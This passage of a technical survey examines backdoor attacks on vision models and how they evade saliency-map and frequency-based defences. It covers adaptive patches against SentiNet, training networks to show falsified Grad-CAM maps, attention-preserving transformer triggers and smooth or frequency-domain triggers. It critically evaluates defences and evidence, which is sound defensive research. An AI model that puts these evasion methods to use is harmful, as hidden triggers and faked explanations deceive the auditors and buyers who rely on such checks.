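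Lite-BD's false alarms again have to be inferred from another measure, its accuracy on clean images. It returns the original image if no alteration changes the label, so it can only lose accuracy on clean images by changing labels that were correct. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10, from 93.3% to 82.6% on German road signs, and from 93.7% to 73.4% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Lite-BD must therefore have treated at least 5.1%, 10.7% and 20.3% of clean images, respectively, as triggered. As with TRIM, a changed label shows that the removed content influenced the prediction, but that content may have been part of the pictured object rather than a trigger.

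## What happens when the attacker expects a saliency map?

Most triggers in the earlier saliency tests came from attackers who did not plan for heatmaps. In an adaptive attack, the attacker expects a heatmap and tries to keep the trigger out of it. Chou and colleagues tried this against their own defence, SentiNet, assuming an attacker who knows how SentiNet works but can alter only a small part of each image.

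### Hiding a patch from Grad-CAM

An attacker with the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects a Grad-CAM heatmap and change the pixels to alter the heatmap. When Chou and colleagues altered every pixel of an image slightly, they produced a heatmap that looked the same as the one for a real adversarial patch. When they altered only the top left corner and tried to move the heat to the bottom right, it stayed near the altered pixels.

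They then tried to make the heat disappear. They started with a working patch and changed it step by step to weaken the Grad-CAM response. The heat faded, but the patch also fooled the model less often. In the main experiment they optimised new patches for both aims, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

α·(fool the model) + (1 − α)·(shrink the heatmap)

For each value of α, 40 patches were made and each was pasted onto 100 photographs. A patch counted as hidden if less than half of it overlapped with the region Grad-CAM marked. Patches made with a larger α fooled the model more often but stayed hidden less often. At the best value of α, the patch both fooled the model and stayed hidden in about 10% of the 4,000 images.

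Chou and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM measures something a strong patch can't do without. The mathematics supports this for networks that average each of the last feature maps and feed the averages to a single linear layer, as ResNets do. The score for label y is then

f_y = b + Σ_k w_k·(1/Z)·Σᵢⱼ A_k,ᵢⱼ

The gradient with respect to every cell of A_k is w_k/Z, so Grad-CAM's weight α_k is also w_k/Z. Before the ReLU removes the negative values, the cells of the map sum to f_y − b. A patch that raises the target label's score by 8 points therefore raises this sum by exactly 8. If the patch affects only the cells near it, the increase has to appear in those cells. The relation is only approximate for the VGG-16 in the experiment, because that network has several layers after the last feature maps.

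The 10% figure could overstate or understate the risk. A patch with 49% of its area inside the marked region counted as hidden, but SentiNet would still cut out that half and might detect that it fools the model. But 10% is also an average over 40 patches, and an attacker who can test patches beforehand would use only the best one.

The more serious limitation is that nobody had tampered with the network. These attackers could change only the patch, while someone who plants a backdoor may also be able to change how the network responds to it.

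### Other ways past SentiNet

SentiNet removes the parts of a mask that belong to other objects in the picture. Chou and colleagues considered a patch that exploits this step by including something that looks like another object. SentiNet would remove that part and test only the rest, which would not work alone. They thought such a patch would be very hard to make, because the model would have to return the target label only when both parts were present. This is reasonable for an unmodified network, but an attacker could train a backdoor to require both parts.

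The SentiNet paper considers only one attack that involves training. SentiNet compares a suspect region with an inert pattern such as random noise, and an attacker could teach the model to react to that pattern. A defender can counter this by choosing the pattern after training. In the face-recognition test, replacing random noise with a checkerboard changed the results by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

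Chou and colleagues could get patches larger than 0.35 of the image's size past SentiNet by making them more transparent, and the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. Noise over an equally large region also lowers the model's confidence, so SentiNet treats the patch as a harmless obstruction. A faint pattern blended over the whole image is an extreme case of the same problem.

Two separate patches were less of a problem for SentiNet, whose masks covered substantial parts of both in 97.4% of cases. This was probably because either patch alone could produce the target label. Chou and colleagues left open the problems of triggers made of disjoint pieces and patches that work on only one image.

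They also chose a slower segmentation method for security. A neural network could segment an image in as little as 0.02 seconds, much faster than their method, but an attacker can control the position and size of the segments it returns. TRIM, the repainting defence from 2026, uses a neural segmentation model and may have the same weakness.

### Training the network to give a false map

A manipulated model can give misleading maps to everyone who inspects it, even without a trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) describes how Heo, Joo and Moon changed a network's weights in 2019 so that it kept its high accuracy but swapped the explanations of two classes, or gave explanations very different from the originals. According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), Viering and colleagues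 manipulated Grad-CAM in a similar way and proposed adding a trigger that brings the original map back, so that an auditor without the trigger would see only the false maps.

Noppel and colleagues combined a false map with an ordinary backdoor. They presented this work in 2023 under the title *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*. Their attacker controls the whole training process and makes the network minimise

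(1 − λ)·(error in the label) + λ·(difference between the map and the desired map)

Here λ sets how much the map matters compared with the label. For clean images, the desired map is the one the original model gave, so the backdoored model also looks normal in routine checks. For triggered images, the attacker can choose any map. Noppel and colleagues tested three choices:

- The label stays correct, but the map shows a fixed shape, such as a square.
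- The label changes to the target label, and the map draws attention away from the trigger. They call this a red herring. In one version the map was a meaningless blur, so that an analyst would think the saliency method had failed and set the image aside.
- The label changes, but the map stays the same as if there were no trigger. This is the full disguise.

The attack can succeed where Chou and colleagues' patches failed because it changes the network itself. In a ResNet, the heat for the target label still has to add up to the label's score, but it no longer has to appear near the trigger. A cell in a late layer receives signals from a wide area of the image, often all of it if the image is small. The network can therefore learn to produce evidence for "automobile" in the cells over a dog's head whenever a white square appears in the corner.

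Noppel and colleagues used a 20-layer ResNet and CIFAR-10. Their main trigger was a 4×4 white square with a black border. They trained one model to fool the plain gradient, another to fool Grad-CAM and a third to fool a propagation-based method, which passes a label's score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons so that every layer has the same total.

They measured the difference between maps in two ways, one of which converts directly to the structural similarity used earlier, where 1 means identical. For the full disguise, the comparison with the original model's maps gives:

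| Saliency method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Similarity, clean images | Similarity, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 91.9% | 100% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.2% | 99.9% | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Propagation-based | 91.1% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The original model's accuracy was 91.9%, so the disguise barely reduced it. Plain gradient maps were the hardest to control. They consist of scattered bright points, and Noppel and colleagues also had trouble making them show large bright areas in the red-herring tests.

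A map could be very similar to the original and still highlight the trigger, because the square covers only 1.6% of the image. Noppel and colleagues' test on SentiNet is better evidence that the trigger is missing from the map, because it measured how much SentiNet's Grad-CAM masks overlapped with the trigger. The overlap was between 0.37 and 0.66 for an ordinary backdoor, depending on the threshold, and practically zero for the disguised one.

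When its mask covers the wrong region, SentiNet pastes an ordinary piece of the picture onto the test images. Noppel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell triggered from clean images using SentiNet's two measurements. The classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the ordinary backdoor but at most 66.4% of the time for the disguised one, where guessing would give 50%. SentiNet itself would probably do worse, because the classifier learned from labelled triggered images, which SentiNet doesn't have. Noppel and colleagues report that the attack also gets past Februus, which would repaint the dog's head and leave the trigger in place.

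These results apply to a supplier who trains the model and knows which saliency method the buyer will use. An attacker who can only add poisoned images to an honest team's training data can't change the training objective to control the saliency map. Noppel and colleagues tested only one small network on 32×32 images. They argue that small images make the attack harder, but did not test larger ones.

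### Defences against a disguised trigger

When Noppel and colleagues trained a model to produce false maps under one saliency method, the false maps generally did not appear under a different method, although they had a mild tendency to carry over between Grad-CAM and the propagation-based method. They therefore suggest comparing several methods. But saliency methods also disagree on ordinary photographs, so relying on disagreement alone would cause many false alarms. It would be more useful to run a covering or paste test on every region that any of the methods marks.

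An attacker could respond by training the model to fool several methods at once. Noppel and colleagues expected this to be possible but left the experiment to future work.

Occlusion seems harder to fool because it measures how the model's output changes when part of the image is covered. If the backdoor depends on a white square in the corner, covering the square should restore the correct label, whatever the gradients show. But a manipulated model might also learn to recognise the grey square used for occlusion and treat those images differently. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) extends this kind of attack to methods that use only a model's outputs, so a defender can't assume that those methods are safe.

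Noppel and colleagues also noticed that their attack changed the network's weights considerably more than an ordinary backdoor did. This could help a defender who can compare the model with the original, but the buyer of a finished model usually can't. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence that extensively uses batch normalisation, the same rescaling layers that Zhou and colleagues adjusted to repair ordinary backdoors.

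Noppel and colleagues doubt that any of these measures would be enough. They think ruling out the attack would require saliency methods that faithfully measure each feature's relevance, which current methods don't do.

### A trigger made of two ordinary objects

An attacker can also choose a trigger that would not look suspicious even in an accurate heatmap. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) used the relation between two objects to attack object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. A person or an umbrella alone does not activate the backdoor, because it depends on how the two boxes overlap.

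This attack requires less control than the explanation-aware backdoor. The attacker changes only the labels of training images that already show the right arrangement, not the pixels or the training process. In the main experiment, this affected 1,779 of 118,287 training images, or 1.5%. The backdoored detectors either labelled the person as a stop sign or failed to detect the person.

Zhao and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, on nine videos. While the umbrella stayed in position, the average success rate was between 98.8% and 99.7%, despite changes in lighting, distance and viewing angle. When the person moved the umbrella, the rate fell to between 95.4% and 98.0%. The backdoor also activated by mistake in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% in the worst case, mostly when the boxes were close to the limits of the chosen arrangement.

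The videos contain about 17,100 frames, which is less than five minutes of footage at 60 frames per second. The three videos with a moving umbrella show only two people and two umbrellas. The success rates are therefore less certain than you might expect from the number of frames.

Zhao and colleagues say that their attack evades three defences, including Grad-CAM. Their evidence for Grad-CAM is one figure with a heatmap for each of the attack's two effects on YOLOv8. For the person labelled as a stop sign, the heat is spread over the person and the umbrella with no unusual hot spot, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the map fails to reveal the trigger. But the trigger consists of a person and an umbrella, so the map arguably marks all of it. A normal detector would probably produce a similar map, so the map is accurate but doesn't help a defender tell whether the detector has a backdoor.

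When the person disappears from the results, there is little to explain, and the heatmap showed no strong response anywhere. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so it would discard the influence of an umbrella that lowers the score for "person". A map of the negative values might show more, but Zhao and colleagues did not try one.

The evidence on the other two defences is also limited. Detector Cleanse, which overlays features of other objects and looks for unusual predictions, flagged 5 of 30 triggered samples when the attack made the detector label a person as a stop sign, and 1 of 30 when it made the detector miss the person. Zhao and colleagues argue that DJANGO, which searches for a trigger much as *Neural Cleanse* does, can't represent a relation between objects, but they give no measured result.

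A covering test might work better than a heatmap here. Zhao and colleagues say Detector Cleanse fails because the added features break the relation between the objects. If so, painting over the umbrella should also break that relation and bring back the label "person". A defender would then know that the umbrella matters, but would still have to work out that its position matters too. A paste test on the umbrella alone would find nothing, as with the two-part patch that Chou and colleagues thought would be very hard to make.

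### Keeping a transformer's attention in place

Vision transformers divide an image into tiles, often 16×16 pixels, and use attention weights to combine information from different tiles. Many attacks on these models draw the model's attention to the trigger, which a defender can notice. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a backdoor that leaves the attention almost unchanged.

The attacker adds a faint trigger pattern, the size of one tile, to the existing pixels. Liu and colleagues alternated between adjusting the pattern and the network, penalizing visible changes and any difference between the attention on a triggered image and on its clean original. The attacker controls the training, as in Noppel and colleagues' attack.

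The trigger also works in any tile. In a small convolutional network, a patch trigger worked almost only in the exact position used in training, but in a transformer it often worked in other tiles too. Liu and colleagues strengthened this effect by varying the trigger's position during training, and the attack success rate averaged 99.13% over all positions and four data sets. A defender therefore can't predict where the trigger will be, even after finding it in another image.

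To see where a model's attention went, Liu and colleagues used Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one map. The distances between the maps of clean and triggered images, with the trigger in the top left tile, were:

| Data | Patch, as in *BadNets* | Warp | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes | 3.25 | 2.04 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 2.69 | 1.28 | 0.37 |
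| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 2.05 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.93 | 1.51 | 1.32 |

PASTA changed the attention least on three of the four data sets. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary patch changed it less, although PASTA's distance fell to 0.52 when the trigger was in the centre and to 0.21 when it was in the bottom right corner.

PASTA also shows the conflict between strength and concealment that Chou and colleagues found. On ten ImageNet classes, its attack success rate was 99.72% with the lightest penalties but 10.80%, about chance, with the heaviest. Unlike the patches against SentiNet, though, PASTA has intermediate settings that make the attack both strong and concealed. An attacker who can train the network can reduce the conflict, but has not removed it.

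Other saliency methods might still find the trigger when the attention map changes only slightly. Attention Rollout doesn't depend on the predicted label, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, computed for the target label, would mark the trigger.

One of their own tests suggests that some information about the trigger remains. With a single trigger in the image, a defence that puts a black square over the place with the most attention lowered the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 61% on average. If the attention were unrelated to the trigger, a small square would seldom cover the trigger's tile, which is one of 196. Either the attention reveals the trigger's location in some images, or the square weakens the backdoor without covering the trigger. The effect was much smaller on the full ImageNet, where the success rate stayed above 90%.

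Liu and colleagues overcame this defence by adding the trigger to ten tiles at once, which raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Another defence, which drops or shuffles tiles and counts label changes, caught 73.4% of CIFAR-10 images with one trigger in a fixed position but only 4.0% of those with ten triggers. However, the published attention distances are for one trigger, and ten might well change the attention more, so the paper doesn't show that the attack can beat these defences while keeping the attention in place.

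Purifying the image may be easier than locating the trigger in this case. Slightly blurring images from ten ImageNet classes with a 5×5 filter lowered a single trigger's success rate from 100% to about 1%, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Even with 20 triggers per image, the success rate after blurring was only 5.66%. Blurring was less reliable on CIFAR-10, where ten triggers still succeeded 61% to 82% of the time. These triggers were not designed to survive blurring, so an attacker who expects blurring might do better.

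### How to judge a heatmap in an attack paper

A heatmap that misses the trigger is weak evidence that an attack is stealthy, because saliency maps often miss ordinary triggers too, as Lin and colleagues' tests showed. Suppose a map misses an ordinary trigger in 40% of images. An author who looks at ten images then has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of finding at least one where the trigger seems hidden.

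An attack paper therefore needs to test an ordinary backdoor as a control, using the same saliency method and the same images. Noppel and colleagues do this by showing maps from an ordinary backdoored model beside those from the disguised one, and by comparing the two numerically with the SentiNet test. For one of their attacks, they also show an example from the 95th percentile, meaning that 95% of the triggered images came closer to the false map than this one did. Such an example is much more informative than a typical or flattering one.

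Liu and colleagues compare PASTA with several other attacks on four data sets, but they measure the distance between whole attention maps. As with structural similarity, a small total distance can hide a clear response in one tile. They could have reported how often the trigger's tile was among the most attended. Zhao and colleagues use neither a score nor a control in their Grad-CAM test. Their argument depends on the heat on the person and the umbrella being normal, which they could have checked against a clean detector's map of the same scene.

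Reported success rates also depend on how a paper defines success. Heo and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the explanation's similarity to a target passed a threshold, so their rate depends on the threshold they chose. Noppel and colleagues avoided this by reporting the differences directly, but they acknowledge that these are hard to interpret without a reference. For a defender who wants to cover the trigger, the overlap between the marked region and the trigger is more useful than either measure, provided that the trigger is confined to one region.

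## What happens when the attacker expects frequency analysis?

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* introduced both the detector with the 98.5% detection rate and a trigger designed to evade it. The detector detects unusual high-frequency energy, so Zeng and colleagues tried to build a trigger with almost none.

### Smooth triggers

The attacker's most obvious option is to blur an existing trigger. Zeng and colleagues passed random patches and ordinary pictures through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes in brightness, and used the results as backdoor triggers in a small CIFAR-10 network. The five blurred triggers had an average attack success rate of 75.54%. They also lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.50% to an average of 76.29%, so an owner who checked it would probably notice a problem.

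Their better method searches for a pattern that minimises

(error in giving triggered images the target label) + λ·(roughness of the pattern)

where λ sets how much smoothness matters. The first term is difficult to compute because it depends on a network that has already been trained with the pattern, so an exact search would have to train a new network for every candidate. Zeng and colleagues approximated the solution using a network trained only on clean images.

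The optimised trigger succeeded on 97.25% of images and left clean accuracy at 84.54%. A blurred patch resembles the soft shading in ordinary photographs, so the two may be hard for a network to distinguish. The optimised trigger contains features that a network learns easily. Its success rate reached about 95% within one pass through the training data, when the network's accuracy on that data was still below 30%.

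Part of that success may come from the pattern itself rather than the backdoor, because the search favours patterns that mislead a clean network, much like the universal adversarial perturbations mentioned at the start. Testing the final trigger on a clean network would show how much the poisoning added.

The average spectrum of 10,000 images with the smooth trigger resembled that of natural images. On German road signs, where the attack success rate was 97.86%, the original detector still caught 55.31% of triggered images. If half of the test images were clean, as in the other experiments, the published scores imply that it also flagged about 11% of the clean ones. The detector therefore did much worse than before but could still partly separate triggered images from clean ones.

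### Retraining the detector

Zeng and colleagues next tried to improve the detector by training it on smooth triggers, starting with a blurred one. The retrained detector recognised that trigger with 95.67% accuracy, but failed on other blurred triggers and on the optimised one.

Retraining the detector on the optimised trigger worked much better. After one training pass over 10,000 clean and 10,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images, the detector identified the optimised trigger with 82.49% accuracy. It also detected 89.37% of images with blurred triggers, which were not in its training data. Rejecting the flagged images cut the optimised trigger's success rate from 97.25% to 19.72%.

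They explain the difference by comparing how the detector represents each kind of image. Images with the optimised trigger were closer to clean images than those with any of the blurred triggers were. A boundary that separates the hardest case from clean images can therefore separate the easier cases too, while a boundary fitted to an easy case may classify harder cases as clean. A defender who trains on known evasions should include the strongest one available.

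The results for road signs were similar:

| Measure | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered images caught | 55.31% | 85.53% |
| Clean images flagged (estimated) | 11% | 13% |
| Attack success rate after rejecting flagged images | 40.97% | 13.27% |

The CIFAR-10 detector's improvement seems to have come with a larger rise in false alarms. The attack's success rate fell from 97.25% to 19.72%, which suggests that the detector caught about 80% of triggered images. If the 82.49% is its accuracy on a half-clean test set, it must also have flagged about 15% of clean images, compared with 2.3% for the original detector. With 20 triggered images among 10,000, that would mean about 16 correct alarms and 1,500 false ones.

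Also removing flagged images from the training set lowered the success rate only slightly more, to 18.03%. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, so a detector that misses a fifth of them leaves about 2% of the training set poisoned, which is often sufficient to plant a backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues also tried Meta Neural Analysis, which examines models instead of images. It trains a classifier to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.0776 for smooth triggers. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the classifier usually rated the clean network as more suspicious, and reversing its ratings would have given 0.92. Training it on smooth triggers raised the AUC to 0.694, but its detection accuracy was only 42.85%.

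None of these tests involves an attacker who responds to the retrained detector. The optimised trigger had to pass through a low-pass filter, but the search for it didn't use any detector, and Zeng and colleagues measured detection on the same trigger they used for retraining. An attacker could compute a new pattern with a different filter or network, or add the retrained detector's output to the search. The 19.72% is therefore the result of only one round of attack and defence.

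### Triggers at chosen frequencies

An attacker can also choose which frequencies to change, and the transform then spreads the change over the pixels. Wang, Yao and colleagues call this method FTrojan in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, the 2022 conference version of their frequency attack. It alters one middle and one high frequency in each 32×32 block of the image's colour channels, where people notice small changes less than they do in brightness.

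Each cosine pattern covers the whole block, so the change is spread thinly over nearly every pixel. On the orthonormal scale used earlier, raising two coefficients by 30 each changes a typical pixel by about 1.3 levels out of 255. The network can still learn the trigger because the same faint pattern recurs in every poisoned image.

In the original preprint, Wang and colleagues moved the CIFAR-10 trigger to several positions in the spectrum. The attack success rate was at least 90.36% at middle and high frequencies, but ranged from 13.72% to 84.16% at low ones. Photographs vary so much at low frequencies that a network probably has trouble picking out a small fixed change there. The lower success rates make it harder for an attacker to move away from the high frequencies that a defender is watching.

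Hammoud and Ghanem choose frequencies using a Fourier heatmap of a clean network. Their attacker trains the model for the victim, while the attacker in FTrojan only supplies poisoned data. On ImageNet, with 1% of the training images poisoned, a trigger succeeded 87.74% of the time when it used the frequencies the clean network was most sensitive to. Triggers at random frequencies succeeded 54% to 57% of the time, and those at the frequencies it was least sensitive to succeeded no more than 23% of the time.

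The choice of frequencies also affects the backdoored network's own heatmap. Random frequencies left scattered hot points, and the least sensitive ones greatly increased sensitivity. The most sensitive frequencies left only mild traces, which supports the earlier suspicion that comparing heatmaps could miss this attack.

FIBA, also from 2022, was designed for medical images and mixes the low-frequency content of another picture into the image. Later papers that used it for comparison obtained different success rates. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* reports at least 98.69% in every test, while Hammoud and Ghanem measured 90.10% on a CIFAR-10 network with 3% of the training images poisoned and 95.86% with 10%.

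### Why saliency-based defences struggle

The Grad-CAM maps of FTrojan images have no unusual hot region. Wang and colleagues found the warm areas similar to those of clean images, though generally a little larger. They compared these examples with maps of pasted triggers, but gave no score. Hammoud and Ghanem show two photographs in which their trigger causes no obvious change in the heatmap. These samples are small, but we would expect this result from a trigger that covers the whole image and changes each pixel only slightly.

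Wang and colleagues also tested FTrojan against Februus, which cuts out and repaints the most salient region:

| Data | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 97.56% → 22.15% | 88.62% → 72.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.42% → 10.60% | 99.55% → 76.73% |

An accuracy of 10.60% on ten classes is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues blame the distortion from removing a large area. But clean images contain no trigger, so the low clean accuracy suggests that Februus was removing too much from every image. Wang and colleagues used its default settings, whereas Doan and colleagues had tuned it for each task to keep the loss of clean accuracy below 2%. With proper tuning, Februus would do much less damage, but it would also repaint less of each image and probably leave even more of the trigger in place.

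The same attacks are easier to find by their frequencies than by their location if the defender uses a suitable detector. Wang and colleagues applied three general outlier-detection methods to the spectra of a training set in which 5% of the images carried the FTrojan trigger. Only about 5% to 6% of the images that the methods ranked as most unusual carried the trigger, so the methods did no better than chance. However, in the tests described earlier, FREAK flagged at least 90% of the images from FTrojan, FIBA, and Hammoud and Ghanem's attack.

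The results probably differ because a general outlier detector uses thousands of coefficients, so two slightly altered ones have little effect on the total. FREAK measures which frequencies influence the prediction, and a backdoor has to change those to work. None of the three attacks was optimised against FREAK, so its results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who expects it.

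### Compression and filtering

A defender who can't find the trigger's frequencies can try to disturb them in every image. JPEG compression rounds the DCT coefficients, usually more coarsely at high frequencies, which can erase a small change. Hammoud and Ghanem found that their attack's success rate fell to almost zero at 20% compression. An autoencoder, a network that condenses an image and then reconstructs it, had a similar effect.

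Wang and colleagues filtered the training data instead. The results for FTrojan were:

| Filter | Road signs, clean accuracy | Road signs, attack success rate | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.63% | 99.25% | 86.05% | 99.97% |
| Gaussian, 3×3 | 90.81% | 8.45% | 69.72% | 26.38% |
| Gaussian, 5×5 | 89.20% | 6.40% | 53.21% | 19.48% |
| Wiener, 3×3 | 92.87% | 3.54% | 70.24% | 9.16% |
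| Wiener, 5×5 | 89.79% | 3.08% | 61.04% | 5.84% |

The Gaussian filter blurs every part of the image equally, while the Wiener filter adapts to local detail. Both stopped most attacks, but on CIFAR-10, whose 32×32 photographs have little detail to lose, even the smallest version lowered clean accuracy by about 16 points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but their results for a third filter, the denoiser BM3D, are less discouraging. Clean accuracy stayed above 81% on CIFAR-10 and above 91% on road signs, and the attack success rate stayed below 20% in every test. Some defenders might accept the accuracy loss of about five points, which is similar to the loss from Lite-BD on CIFAR-10.

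An attacker who expects compression can train the network on compressed copies of the triggered images. Hammoud and Ghanem did this and kept the attack's success rate above 80% even beyond 25% compression, by which point the network had lost 10 points of accuracy on clean images. A defender therefore can't stop this attack by compressing more strongly.

The improvement does cost the attacker something when few images are poisoned. These are the CIFAR-10 success rates on images that nobody compressed:

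| Share of training images poisoned | Ordinary attack | Trained on compressed images | Trained on compressed and autoencoded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 72.31% | 18.02% | 3.08% |
| 1% | 99.44% | 96.48% | 90.11% |
| 3% | 99.79% | 99.34% | 98.46% |

The network has to learn several versions of the trigger, so each version gets fewer examples. An attacker who controls training can poison more images to make up for this. An attacker who can add only a few pictures to a public data set would have a harder choice between an attack that survives compression and one that works reliably on uncompressed images.

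Smooth triggers avoid much of this problem because compression and blurring mostly remove high frequencies. In Miah and Bi's tests, resizing the image disabled most patches but hardly affected the smooth trigger. A defender who plans to filter images therefore needs to test the filter on low-frequency triggers too.

### Hiding in pixels and frequencies at once

FTrojan's trigger is hard to see in the pixels but leaves a regular trace in the spectrum. Some later attacks are designed to keep the changes small in both. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* searches for which frequencies to change and how to change them, and limits the distance between the clean and triggered spectra. It sets no separate limit on pixel changes, and doesn't need one if the DCT is orthonormal, because the sum of squared changes is then the same in both domains.

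A small total change to the spectrum may still be easy to detect. Adding 30 to a coefficient that normally varies by 500 is hard to notice, but adding 30 to one that is normally close to zero is easy to notice, even though both changes move the spectrum the same distance. An attacker who wants to avoid a trained detector therefore also has to consider how much each frequency varies in clean images.

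*A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* presents DUBA, an attack that adds fine detail from another picture to a clean image, then blends the result with the clean image's spectrum to make the trace fainter. It also uses a weaker trigger during training than in the attack itself, so that the poisoned training images are harder to notice. Across four data sets and three networks, the attack success rate was at least 99.02%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

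Too much softening weakens the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 99.98% when the blend kept 70% of the altered image's spectrum, but it fell to 70.11% when the blend kept 30% and to 20% when it kept 10%.

DUBA is one of the few attacks whose designers tested it on a trained frequency detector, the one by Zeng and colleagues. The reported detection rates were:

| Attack | Detection rate |
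|---|---|
| Patch | 91.72% |
| Blended picture | 96.41% |
| Warp | 68.95% |
| FIBA | 58.2% |
| DUBA | 49.96% |

*A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* treats a rate below 50% as evidence of evasion, but the meaning of its 49.96% figure depends on how it was calculated. If it is the share of triggered images that the detector flagged, the detector caught about half of them, which would be useful to the defender if it flagged only about 2% of clean images, as in the original CIFAR-10 tests. If it is the accuracy on a half-clean test set, the detector did no better than guessing, and DUBA evaded it completely. A figure so close to 50% suggests accuracy, but we can't be sure without the false positive rate.

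The detector had also not been retrained on DUBA images. Retraining had helped a great deal with the smooth trigger, so it would be the natural next test. DUBA's trace might be too faint for retraining to work, but the detector's failure without retraining doesn't show that.

The other defences in the paper mostly look for small patches or strong, fixed triggers. *Neural Cleanse* gave DUBA an anomaly index of 1.22, below the usual threshold of 2, compared with 4.28 for a patch. STRIP also failed to separate DUBA images from clean ones. In the published Grad-CAM examples, the heat stays on the object for DUBA but moves to the trigger for the patch. The patch serves as a control, which some attack papers lack, but there is again no localisation score.

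The paper also shows that DUBA's changes are barely visible under three other transforms unless magnified tenfold, and predicts that the triggers will probably escape future detectors based on such transforms. That prediction goes too far, because a trained detector can magnify a faint signal by giving it a large weight, and so may detect a difference that people can't see. However, the published pictures show the difference from the clean original, and a defender usually doesn't have that original.

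### What the attacker gives up in image quality

Attack papers often measure visible damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the altered image is closer to the original. DUBA scored 37.98 decibels on CIFAR-10, a typical change of about 3 levels per pixel. FTrojan scored 40.9, or about 2 levels. Both changes would be hard to see.

However, scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking attacks. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* reports a PSNR of 30.56 for FIBA on ImageNet photographs, while Hammoud and Ghanem report 18.05, which means a squared error almost 18 times as large. The two experiments may have used different amounts of the other picture. FTrojan's structural similarity on ImageNet is 0.727 in Wang and colleagues' paper but 0.9942 in Hammoud and Ghanem's. A stronger trigger generally succeeds more often and does more visible damage, so a fair comparison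 needs success rate and image quality measured in the same setting.

The image scores are also a poor guide to frequency detection. PSNR depends only on the total squared change, so two attacks with the same PSNR can change completely different parts of the spectrum, and a detector may easily spot only one of them.

### Newer attacks

In 2025, another group combined the cosine and wavelet transforms to hide a trigger in an image's fine diagonal detail, which people notice least. The attack's success rate was close to 100%, and clean accuracy was near 94%. A stronger trigger raised the success rate but made the images look worse. The attack evaded *Neural Cleanse*, STRIP and two methods for repairing the model, and the Grad-CAM maps of triggered images looked like those of clean images.

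The tests did not include a trained frequency detector, which is a serious gap for this attack. Photographs have little energy in fine diagonal detail, so a trigger there might be easier for Zeng and colleagues' detector to find than one at low frequencies.

*3S-Attack*, from July 2025, also tries to hide the trigger from defences that examine a model's internal features. Many of these look for triggered images that activate different neurons from clean images with the same label. The attacker designs the trigger using Grad-CAM, a saliency method that a defender would use to find it. Running Grad-CAM on a preliminary model identifies features typical of a class. The attacker then adds these features to other images through the frequency domain and limits the change to each pixel.

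The attacker needs access only to the training data, whereas earlier attacks that hid in the internal features also required control over training. *3S-Attack* reports high success rates with smaller changes to the pixels and spectrum than widely used attacks make. It calls Zeng and colleagues' trained classifier one of the main frequency defences, so the most informative measurements would be that classifier's detection and false positive rates before and after retraining on the new trigger.

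Like the smooth trigger, this trigger needs to be tested on a clean model, because real class features might produce the target label in some images even without a backdoor. These features also make a normal-looking heatmap or spectrum harder to interpret, since part of the trigger may be an ordinary feature.
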